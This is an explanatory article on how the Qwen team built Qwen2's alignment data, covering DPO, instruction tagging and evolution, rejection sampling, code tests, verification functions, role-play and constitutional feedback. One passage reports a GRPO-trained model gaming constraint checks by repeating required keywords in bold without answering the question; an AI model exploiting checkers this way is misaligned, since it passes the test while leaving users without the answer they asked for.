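# Qwen2's automated synthesis of alignment data

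## What the data was for and where the instructions came from

Qwen2 is a family of large language models (neural networks that produce text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time) that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in June 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team described it the following month in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024). Four of the five models have 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The fifth has 57 billion but uses only 14 billion of them for each token. All five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Alibaba has since moved on to Qwen4. Its flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Its latest open model is Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens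 Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Each Qwen2 model comes in a base version and an instruct version. The base model was pretrained to predict the next token on more than 7 trillion tokens of text. It continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The instruct model is the base model trained further on requests and good answers. Yang and colleagues wanted this training to improve coding, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and to align the model's output with human values. Developers have usually paid people to write or judge the examples. The Qwen team aimed to use as little of this labour as possible, and had language models and ordinary programs make much of the data.

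### Demonstrations, preferences and DPO

Demonstration data consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an instruction (a request to the model) and $y$ is a satisfactory response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce $y$ when given $x$. It does this by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, averaged over the pairs, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the response. The loss does not measure the quality of $y$, so if a response contains a mistake, SFT trains the model to reproduce the mistake along with the rest.

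Preference data consists of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, an instruction with a better and a worse response. Qwen2 learned from these through direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced this method as a simpler alternative to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to the original model.

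DPO does without the separate reward model, and the derivation is short. Suppose some function $r(x, y)$ scores responses, and the goal is a high score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it. The best possible model $\pi$ for that goal satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

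where $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is expensive to estimate but depends only on the instruction. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same instruction, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. That leaves a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two language models:

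$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

This loss trains the model to make $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$ than it was under the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the better response and halved that of the worse one, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14 and the loss has fallen to about 0.63. The gradient includes a weight that is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as it gets the order right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

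The formula works whether a person or an automated test makes the comparison, as long as $y^+$ is the better response. For example, a pair can come from running two programs and seeing which one works.

### Collaborative annotation

The Qwen team built its alignment data in two stages. It calls the first stage "collaborative data annotation" because models prepare the instructions and people judge the responses.

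The raw material was a large collection of existing instructions. To find out what was in it, the team used InsTag, a tagger that Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) presented in *#InsTag*. In that paper, ChatGPT labels each instruction with the intentions it contains, without a fixed list of labels. On public fine-tuning datasets, this produced more than 100,000 different tags, many of them different wordings of the same idea. Lu and colleagues dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardizing capitalization, special characters and word endings reduced the number to 7,157, and merging tags with close meanings ("information request", "request for information") reduced it to 6,587. They also merged tags that nearly always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

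GPT-4 checked the tags on 2,000 instructions and found no wrong tag in 96.1% of them. It also checked whether a tag kept the same meaning across instructions in another 2,000 cases, and 86.6% passed. Three human annotators, by majority vote, found no errors, but they checked only 40 cases. For Qwen2, people reviewed and refined the extracted tags by hand.

Tags can be used to measure a dataset's diversity, as the share of all tags it covers, and its complexity, as the average number of tags per instruction. Lu and colleagues tested whether these measures matter by choosing 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,044, starting with the most heavily tagged and taking those that added a new tag. The chosen set covered every tag and averaged 16.56 tags per example, against 4.48 in the pool. They used it to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, which then scored 6.44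 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of ten. The best rival built on the same LLaMA model scored 6.39 with about 125,000 training examples, roughly twenty times as many. The gap in scores is about the size of the noise in GPT-4's marking, so it is safer to treat the two models as tied. A better-controlled comparison also suggests that the measures matter. Ten selected sets of 6,000, all with more tags per example than the pool, each did better than a random 6,000.

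To build Qwen2, Yang and colleagues judged each tagged instruction on tag diversity, semantic richness, complexity and completeness of intent, and kept a representative set. InsTag provides measures of diversity and complexity. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they measured richness or completeness, or how many instructions they kept.

The team then made the instructions harder by prompting Qwen models to add constraints or requirements. It calls this step instruction evolution and cites a method from *Tree-Instruct* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In response to a single prompt, a model parses an instruction into a tree of its meaning, adds a set number of nouns or verbs as new nodes, and turns the larger tree back into a sentence. In one example, adding ten nodes to a short instruction about curbing air pollutants extends it to cover different altitudes, emissions from factories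 and vehicles, monitoring equipment and the enforcement of regulations. The tree keeps the rewritten instruction on its original subject. WizardLM, an earlier method, just prompts a model for a more complex version, and after three rounds the same instruction included references to quantum principles and sustainable socio-economic progress.

Zhao and colleagues rewrote 1,000 instructions this way and fine-tuned models on the results. Adding 3, 6 and 10 nodes brought gains of 13%, 20% and 26% over the original instructions. But adding ten nodes also raised the average length from 186 tokens to 607, so they trained on 4,000 of the simple instructions to match the total number of tokens. The ten-node version still kept a gain of more than 15%, which suggests that length explains some of the improvement but not all of it.

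Those figures do not transfer directly to Qwen2. In the experiment, GPT-4 both rewrote the instructions and answered them, whereas the Qwen team used its own models to rewrite instructions. The aims also differed somewhat, because the Qwen team wanted a range of difficulty, while Zhao and colleagues got better results from the hardest instructions alone than from working up from easy to hard.

Annotators looked at responses only at this stage. The team generated several responses to each instruction, using Qwen models of different sizes and different generation strategies, and annotators ranked them by preference. Each ranking can supply data for both kinds of training. The top response can become a demonstration if it also meets set criteria, and any higher-ranked response can form a preference pair with a lower-ranked one. Annotators only had to compare answers, which is usually easier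 than writing them.

### Why the team automated the rest

Yang and colleagues give a practical reason for going further, which is that annotation quality is hard to maintain at scale when the work requires expertise, experience, care or patience. Someone who cannot follow a long derivation cannot judge which of two derivations is sound, and few annotators can find and fix subtle bugs hundreds of times a day.

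The team matched the method to the kind of task. For mathematics and similar problems, rejection sampling has a model write several solutions and keeps those that reach the right final answer by reasonable steps. Execution feedback runs generated code against generated tests, and uses small Python programs to check whether a response obeys a stated constraint such as a length limit. Data repurposing starts with good existing material, such as a literary work or a character's Wikipedia profile, and has a model write instructions for it. Constitutional feedback gives a model written principles and has it produce some responses that follow them and some that break them.

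### Self-Instruct as a point of comparison

The idea that a language model can make its own fine-tuning data predates 2024. The best-known earlier method is Self-Instruct, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI. Self-Instruct solves a different part of the problem from Qwen2's synthesis.

Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with one worked example. The loop then runs as follows:

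1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two generated in earlier rounds, and show them to GPT-3 as examples so that it writes new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, one whose answer comes from a small set of labels.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an output for the instruction. For most tasks the input comes first. For classification tasks the label comes first and GPT-3 writes an input to fit it, because starting with the input can produce examples biased towards one label. Asked for exercises in spotting grammar errors, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
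4. Add the instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much of their wording two texts share in the same order.

Further rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs or are too long or too short, as well as duplicates and cases where the same input has different outputs. The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output examples.

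Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material and tested it on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Its ROUGE-L score, this time measured against reference answers, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

The data behind this jump was not very accurate. One of the paper's authors checked 200 random instructions with one example each. Of the instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable, and the instruction, input and output were all sound in just 54% of cases. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right. They also report that the untuned GPT-3 wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop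 when it should have. A model like that could learn a lot from answers in the right format, even if their content was wrong.

By the time of Qwen2, the Qwen team already had instruct models from earlier generations. It wanted better mathematics and code, where training on a well-formed but wrong answer teaches the model the error. It also had plenty of instructions, so it focused on the responses. Self-Instruct mainly supplies new instructions and filters them for novelty, while Qwen2's synthesis mainly supplies responses and, where it can, filters them for correctness. The division is not perfect, since data repurposing also generates instructions, and checking the final answer is little help in judging a poem. Still, Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter would pass a novel instruction with a false answer, which rejection sampling is meant to catch.

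### How the team trained on the data

The demonstration set had more than 500,000 examples, covering instruction following, coding, mathematics, logical reasoning, role-playing, multilingual use and safety. The team ran SFT over it twice, with sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. They gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $7 \times 10^{-7}$. To limit overfitting, they applied a weight decay of 0.1, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, and capped the size of gradients at 1.0.

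Preference training followed in two phases. Yang and colleagues classify both as RLHF, although the loss is DPO and some of the preferences come from programs and models. The offline phase applied DPO to a stored set of pairs. In the online phase, the model being trained wrote several responses to an instruction, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair for DPO. DPO was meant to make a reward model unnecessary, but this phase used one to choose the pairs.

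The extra phase is useful because it draws fresh samples from the model being trained, and these reveal its current mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues set up DPO for pairs generated by the reference model itself, and they note a mismatch when the pairs come from elsewhere. Qwen2's human-ranked responses came from models of several sizes, so many of the stored pairs used to train any one model were probably generated by other models.

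Preference training can also damage abilities that a model already has, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. To limit it, the team used the Online Merging Optimizer, which its own members Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) described in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. This one mixes into every change a little of the direction in which SFT had moved the model. In the variant that did best in their tests, each step is

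$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (1 - \alpha)\, F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\, F(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change that an ordinary optimizer would make and $F$ keeps a random fraction of the entries and sets the others to zero. The weight $\alpha$ is tiny because the pull repeats at every step; average benchmark scores peaked at $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

Lu and colleagues tried it on three models with 1.8, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with AdamW, a standard optimizer, it raised the average over 12 benchmarks by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points, and it raised both of their measures of human preference for every model. These gains are modest, but the tax was also modest in their runs, where plain DPO with AdamW did not lower any model's overall average. It did lower scores on particular skills. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 75.0 to 71.7 on a test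 for unwanted switching between languages, and from 23.0 to 22.1 on code. They did not test a model close to 72 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues thus report fairly complete settings for SFT but leave out much about the data. They do not give the share of examples that came from each of the four methods, or from human ranking, so nobody outside the team can tell whether human-ranked answers make up a tenth of the 500,000 demonstrations or more than half. They do not print the prompts, release the datasets, or name the instruction collections they started from. They also omit the number of preference pairs, the models that generated the synthetic responses, and the data used to train the reward model.

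## Answers a program can check: mathematics, code and stated constraints

When a program could check an answer, the Qwen team used that check instead of an annotator's judgment. Models wrote many candidate answers, and programs sorted them by whether a math answer matched the known result, code passed its tests, or a reply stayed within a length limit.

### Rejection sampling

For problems with a definite final answer, Yang and colleagues sampled solutions, which they call reasoning paths. They kept a path as a demonstration if it reached the right answer and the model also judged it reasonable. They made the preference data by pairing correct paths with incorrect ones.

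The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and throwing away the draws that fail a test. Leaving aside the judgment of reasonableness, the surviving paths follow the model's own distribution, restricted to correct answers:

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{correct}) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{p(x)}$$

Rejection sampling cannot supply a solution that the sampling model would never write. It also favours easy problems. If a single attempt at problem $x$ succeeds with probability $p(x)$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p(x))^k$, which rises with $p(x)$. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, that chance is about 34% with eight attempts and more than 99% with a hundred.

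Yang and colleagues do not say how many paths they sampled or where the reference answers came from. They cite *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) for the method. Five of the Alibaba paper's eight authors also worked on Qwen2. The paper uses GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 7,473 training questions.

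Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a pretrained model on GSM8K's training solutions. This model then wrote $k$ new solutions to every training question at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the output is. A program discarded any solution with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. It kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct list of equations, so solutions that differed only in wording counted once. It treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different, since a model can learn from both that the order does not matter. Yuan and colleagues then added the surviving solutions to the original ones and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set.

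An invented example shows how Qwen2's rule and the equation filter would work together. A box holds 12 pencils. Ana buys 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils, so she has 30 left. The model writes eight paths, and five of them reach 30:

- Two paths compute 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30.
- One computes 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30.
- One takes the 6 pencils out of a single box: 12 − 6 = 6, 2 × 12 = 24, 24 + 6 = 30.
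- One computes 3 + 12 = 15 and 15 × 2 = 30, which is sound arithmetic but makes no sense as a solution.

The model judges the last path unreasonable, which leaves four. Two of those have the same equations, so removing one leaves three demonstrations. Each can be paired with any of the three wrong paths, giving up to nine preference pairs.

The table shows the procedure's effect on Meta's LLaMA models. Each score is the percentage of GSM8K test questions the model answered correctly in one attempt. The last column counts the different lists of equations among the model's own correct paths.

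| Model | Original solutions only | With its own paths, $k = 100$ | With paths pooled from all five models | Distinct paths per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.1 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 2.78 |

Paths from the four smaller models alone took LLaMA-7B to 49.3, so the 33B model added almost nothing to the pool. The 33B model got 88.7 of every 100 samples right, but the correct samples used only 2.78 different lists of equations. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model memorised the training solutions and mostly repeated them. Paths from other models raised the 33B model's score to 57.9, so a lack of variety explains much of the flat result.

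Even so, 3.3 points is a much smaller gain than LLaMA-7B's 13.2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a better model has already learned more reasoning in pretraining, so extra solutions to the same questions add less. A 65B model gained nothing even from the pool of four. Qwen2's largest model was stronger than any of these. Harder problems or a mixture of sampling models might have kept the paths varied, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether they used either.

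Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Yuan and colleagues put the compute for 100 paths per question at about 4,300 GPU-hours for the 65B model, compared with 74 for ordinary fine-tuning. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) checks solutions while the model is still generating them, so that bad ones can be stopped early. In one example, the model multiplies 3 by 60 instead of 4 by 60, and a conventional pipeline generates all 875 tokens before rejecting the solution. Across five models and seven benchmarks, stopping early saved between 11% and 77% of the tokens.

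### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The reasoning path that doubled 15 to get 30 would pass every filter in Yuan and colleagues' procedure, because its answer and arithmetic are correct. SFT would then train the model to reproduce its flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning is more likely to pass when a question has few possible answers, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

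Qwen2's safeguard was the model's own judgment of whether a path was reasonable. Yang and colleagues do not report how many paths the model rejected or how often people agreed with its judgments. If the misconception that produced a path also affects the model's judgment, the model will probably accept the path.

In preference data, a reasoning path marked wrong may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole path. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, suggest that labels based only on the final answer may be too coarse to identify good negative examples.

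Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a stricter filter. The developers sample four reasoning paths per question and check each final answer. A language model then scores how coherent the reasoning is and how well its steps fit the image. The developers also favour questions on which the surviving paths agree, which helps guard against lucky guesses but does little against a mistake that the model makes every time.

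### Running code against tests

For coding tasks, Qwen's models wrote both the solutions and the tests. A solution that passed the tests could serve as a demonstration or form a preference pair with one that failed.

Checking code by running it is only as reliable as the tests. If a sorting function breaks on an empty list and no test includes one, the broken function becomes a training demonstration. An error shared by the solution and the tests does more damage. Suppose a model writes both code and tests that treat the median of an even number of values as the upper of the middle two instead of their average. The wrong program then passes while a correct one fails, and the resulting preference pair trains the model to prefer the wrong program.

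*REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how common bad tests are. It used a language model to write tests for functions from public code repositories. Three graduate students examined 20 examples before the final filtering and rejected the tests in 7. High coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the function's code, doesn't guarantee good tests, because a test that calls the function and checks nothing can still reach 100%. GPT-4o was a better filter than coverage. It approved 10 of the 20 sets of tests, and the students agreed with it on 9, but it also rejected 4 good ones.

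Xie and colleagues had a working version of each function from its repository, which was an advantage over starting with only an instruction. Their tests compare a new solution's behaviour with that of the original, so the model never has to predict the correct output. Yang and colleagues mention no such reference version and do not describe how they checked their tests.

The method seems to help when the tests are good. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a later Qwen model for programming, on the original functions, and its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark rose from 79.3 to 80.5. Adding the model's own solutions that passed the tests raised the score to 84.8. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the extra 4.3 points represent about seven problems. On RepoEval, which uses code from real repositories, the extra gain was 0.8 points.

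### Checking stated constraints

Models also wrote the small Python programs, or verification functions, that check stated constraints. For these Yang and colleagues cite AutoIF, a method from within the Qwen team that Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, describe in full:

1. People write a small set of seed constraints, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'". A model writes more of them, under orders to stick to things that Python can easily check.
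2. For each constraint, the model writes many verification functions and test cases. A test case is a sample response with the verdict that it should receive.
3. A program runs every function on every test case. It keeps a function that runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case on which more than half of the functions give the expected verdict.
4. The model translates each surviving function back into words. A smaller model compares this description with the original constraint, and Dong and colleagues drop the constraint if the two contradict each other. This removes about 15%.
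5. They attach each remaining constraint to 16 real user questions, and the model writes eight responses to each combination. A response must pass more than half of the functions.
6. The model scores how well the response answers the question, and anything below 8 out of 10 goes. This catches clashes such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit.

For preference pairs, a response that passes more than half of the functions counts as positive and one that passes none counts as negative.

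Take the constraint "Keep your response under 20 characters in length", attached to a question about whether the model knows a certain English test. Suppose three functions survive, one of which counts words instead of characters. That function could easily pass step 3, because it gives the right verdict on "Yes." and on a long paragraph. Now the model replies "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." This has 27 characters and five words, so it breaks the constraint but passes the function that counts words. The reply is therefore neither positive nor negative, and the pair is lost. Only a reply of 20 words or more fails all three functions, so every negative is far too long and no pair shows where the limit is.

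If two of the three functions counted words, the same reply would pass as a positive example. The vote in step 3 measures only whether the functions and test cases agree, and one model wrote them all, so they may share a mistake. Translating the function back into words gives some protection, but the same model translates it.

Dong and colleagues tested AutoIF on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of checkable constraint. Under strict scoring per prompt, a response must satisfy every constraint in the prompt exactly. Qwen2-7B's score rose from 37.7 to 40.7 with SFT on data generated by Qwen2-72B-Instruct. It reached 44.0 with online DPO, in which the verification functions sort new responses from the model being trained. Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score rose from 77.1 to 80.2 with online DPO on data it had generated itself. Both models also gained more than four points on FollowBench,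 where GPT-4 judges more open-ended constraints.

These gains do not measure what the method contributed to Qwen2. Dong and colleagues used in-house Qwen2 weights that the team had not specifically optimised for following instructions. The released 72B model was trained differently and scored 77.6.

The ablations are more informative about the method itself. They use loose scoring, which forgives things like an extra opening line. Qwen2-7B's score rose from 43.6 to 46.6 with the full method. Removing all the quality checks lowered the score by 2.2 points, so most of the gain depended on filtering. The vote between functions and test cases contributed the most of any single check, at 1.6 points, and the translation back into words contributed 0.8.

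The choice of model to write the data mattered far more. Qwen2-7B scored 59.5 when GPT-4 wrote the data. GPT-4's dataset was also larger, with 25,000 demonstrations against 10,000 and 15,000 preference pairs against 4,000, so quality may not explain the whole difference. The advantage disappeared on FollowBench, where the model trained on GPT-4's data scored 55.7 and the one trained on Qwen's data scored 56.6.

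### The same checkers as rewards

Developers now often skip the stored dataset and use the checker's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one instruction, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the pencil example, with a reward of 1 for each of the five right answers and 0 for each of the three wrong ones, the advantages are about 0.77 and −1.29. The response that reaches 30 through nonsensical reasoning gets the same 0.77 as the sound ones. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

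Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection sampling on mathematics. In each round of their rejection sampling, the current model attempted 1,024 problems four times each and then trained on its correct answers. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three tests from 23.6 to 52.3. DPO in repeated rounds reached 48.8, and GRPO reached 56.3. Rejection sampling rose to 56.1 with two corrections borrowed from reinforcement learning, which account for how the model has changed since it generated the samples.

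So keeping only the correct answers sacrificed very little performance here. Rejection sampling improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it as the model's outputs lost variety, much as Yuan and colleagues' 33B model had run short of new reasoning paths. Qwen2's demonstrations were a fixed set, so these results are better evidence for the value of the checks than for how well a single round of sampling works.

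Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage on stated constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model once with DPO and once with GRPO, using the same prompts and verification functions. The model scored 79.7 on IFEval after DPO and 89.7 after GRPO. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the DPO pairs used responses from five other models, while GRPO trained on the model's own responses.

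The gap between DPO and GRPO almost disappeared on constraints that the model had not practised. Pyatkin and colleagues measured this with IFBench, which they built from 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. DPO scored 29.3 and GRPO 30.6. Leading models of the time scored below 50, though many scored above 80 on IFEval. Skill at checkable constraints therefore transfers only partly to new ones, and a high IFEval score may mostly reflect practice on its 25 constraint types.

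Models follow constraints better when they are trained on a wider variety of them. Pyatkin and colleagues added 29 new types of constraint to those in IFEval and put several in each prompt. Training on these prompts with GRPO raised the model's score from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench and from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval.

It also made the model worse at answering the question. One prompt contained a word problem about flower prices and required certain keywords and highlighted passages, and the model just repeated the keywords in bold. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward model's score for the whole response brought that back to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30. AutoIF uses its relevance score to guard against the same failure when building a dataset.

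*VerIF* (2025) likewise combines code checks with a language model's judgment in the reward. The full version scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 74.7 without the language model and 76.2 for one variant without the code checks.

The Qwen team kept Qwen2's checks for Qwen2.5. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes rejection sampling for mathematics, now guided by a reward model and annotated answers. The team ran unit tests on code and had models write verification functions for constraints. It then applied these checks to fresh responses to new questions, producing about 150,000 preference pairs for DPO, which were reviewed by both people and programs. The team kept the checkers for this stage because reward models have difficulty evaluating reasoning and factual accuracy. Qwen2.5 also added GRPO, but its rewards came from a model trained on preferences.

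Rejection sampling is also still used alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses it between two reinforcement learning stages. The first stage produces a model that reasons well, and the developers filter this model's outputs to get about a million examples. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and other data before the second stage begins. They consider reinforcement learning a resource-intensive way to produce reasoning at scale, and they start from a fresh copy to avoid inheriting the narrow range of outputs that reinforcement learning causes.

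## Answers no program can check: writing, role-play and safety

A program cannot check whether a story is moving, a chatbot sounds like Sherlock Holmes, or a reply to someone in distress is considerate. For tasks like these, the Qwen team started from text that people had already written well, or told a model what kind of answer to write and relied on it to do so. The team could not generate many answers and keep the ones that passed a test.

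### Writing instructions for existing works

Yang and colleagues point out that annotators without special training find it hard to write skilled literary responses. Data repurposing avoids this problem by taking a good public-domain work and having a model write an instruction to pair with it.

Describing a good short story takes careful reading but not the talent needed to write one, and language models could already do it in 2024. The response is the story itself, written entirely by a human, so clumsy phrasing in the instruction does little harm. A mismatch between the two does more harm because it trains the model to disregard part of a request, as when the instruction asks for a happy ending and the story ends sadly.

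The instructions varied in detail. In O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi", for example, a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch while he sells the watch to buy her combs. A short instruction for this text might ask for a story about a poor couple at Christmas, which leaves the model to invent the plot. A long one might give the plot, the narrator's tone and the length, which trains the model to carry out a plan. A prompt in *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) specifies an instruction of about 20, 50, 100 or 200 words covering the document's topics, structure, style and length. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which applies the idea to the humanities and social sciences, also requires that the instruction not hint at a source text, since real users rarely have one in mind.

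Public-domain works are mostly old, so a model trained on them may pick up dated prose. The 32,768-token limit on training sequences also rules out most complete novels. Yang and colleagues mention only demonstration data here, with no rejected responses. They could have generated rejected responses by having a model attempt the same instructions, but DPO might then have taught the model to tell old prose from new instead of good from bad.

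They also mention no check that an instruction fits its text, though instruction backtranslation includes one. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took the name from machine translation, where researchers pair human sentences in the target language with machine-made source sentences. Li and colleagues used 3,200 human-written examples to train two copies of LLaMA, one to predict the instruction from the response and the other to answer instructions. The first copy wrote instructions for 502,133 passages from the web. The second rated each pair out of five, and Li and colleagues trained a better model on the best pairs. That model rated all the pairs again, leaving 41,821 with a score of at least 4.5.

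LLaMA-65B, fine-tuned on these pairs and the original examples, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the same human-written collection, won 71.8%. When Li and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs that had not been filtered, adding more pairs did not improve it.

The Qwen team chose literary works, so it did not need the filter to remove bad web text, but the filter would still have been useful for removing instructions that do not fit the text. There is also little evidence that the method improves creative writing in particular. The extra data fixed the starting model's failures on 41 of 251 test prompts, but only six of those were writing tasks. *HoWToBench* (2026) uses the same reversal to build a writing test. The instruction includes a model's summary of a human text, and the text itself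 is the reference answer. The test measures how well models write, not whether training on such pairs improves their writing.

### Role-play from encyclopedia articles

Wikipedia has an article on Edward III but no conversations with him. For role-play, therefore, models had to write both the questions and the answers, and only the facts came from people. The Qwen team used a method called Ditto, which Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*, had developed at Alibaba. All four of its authors also worked on Qwen2. It has four steps:

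1. Collect profiles of 3,902 characters. Each combines a description and key facts from Wikidata, a structured database, with the character's Wikipedia article.
2. Pair each character with another at random, show a model both profiles, and have it write questions that one could answer and the other could not. Alice can talk about the Cheshire Cat but should know nothing of the television series *Family Guy*.
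3. Give the model a question along with the character's profile, and have it answer in character. This makes the task much like a reading comprehension test.
4. Remove the profile from the training example, leaving only a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England", and fine-tune the model on the conversations.

The last step trains the model to reproduce, without notes, the answers it first wrote with them. That should work well if pretraining covered the character, but if the character is obscure, it could encourage the model to make up details.

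Lu and colleagues tested the method on 100 other characters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Identity is the share of conversations in which the judge picked the right character out of four. Knowledge is a score from 1 to 10, marked against reference facts. Rejection is how accurately the model turned down questions its character could not have answered. The starting models were earlier-generation Qwen-Chat models trained without role-play data.

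| Starting model | Identity | Knowledge | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 0.60 → 0.78 | 3.13 → 3.81 | 0.65 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.52 → 0.82 | 3.87 → 4.97 | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0.52 → 0.90 | 4.15 → 6.03 | 0.68 → 0.80 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 0.54 → 0.90 | 4.92 → 6.64 | 0.67 → 0.82 |

GPT-4 scored 0.80, 7.62 and 0.85, so the 72B model was better at staying in character but knew less.

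Lu and colleagues then trained each size of model on conversations written by each of the others. Every student scored higher than its teacher on identity, so even a 1.8B model could write conversations good enough to teach a larger one to stay in character. Students generally scored below their teachers on knowledge, though the teachers had the advantage of being given the profiles. The 1.8B student's knowledge score rose only slightly as its teacher grew to 72B, and the 72B student of a 1.8B teacher scored about as well as a 7B model trained on its own conversations. A large Qwen2 model could thus have written role-play data for the whole family, but the smaller models would have learned to stay in character more easily than they learned facts about the characters.

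The generated questions were noisy even with a 72B model, and Lu and colleagues expect cleaning them by hand to help. They also warn that a model trained this way may produce harmful content if users push it to, because the method adds little safety training. The Qwen team handled safety separately.

### Constitutional AI

For safety and values, the team used constitutional feedback. The team compiled principles to follow and principles to avoid, then had models write responses that obeyed or broke them. It used these responses as material for both demonstrations and preference pairs. The name comes from a rather different method developed by the AI company Anthropic.

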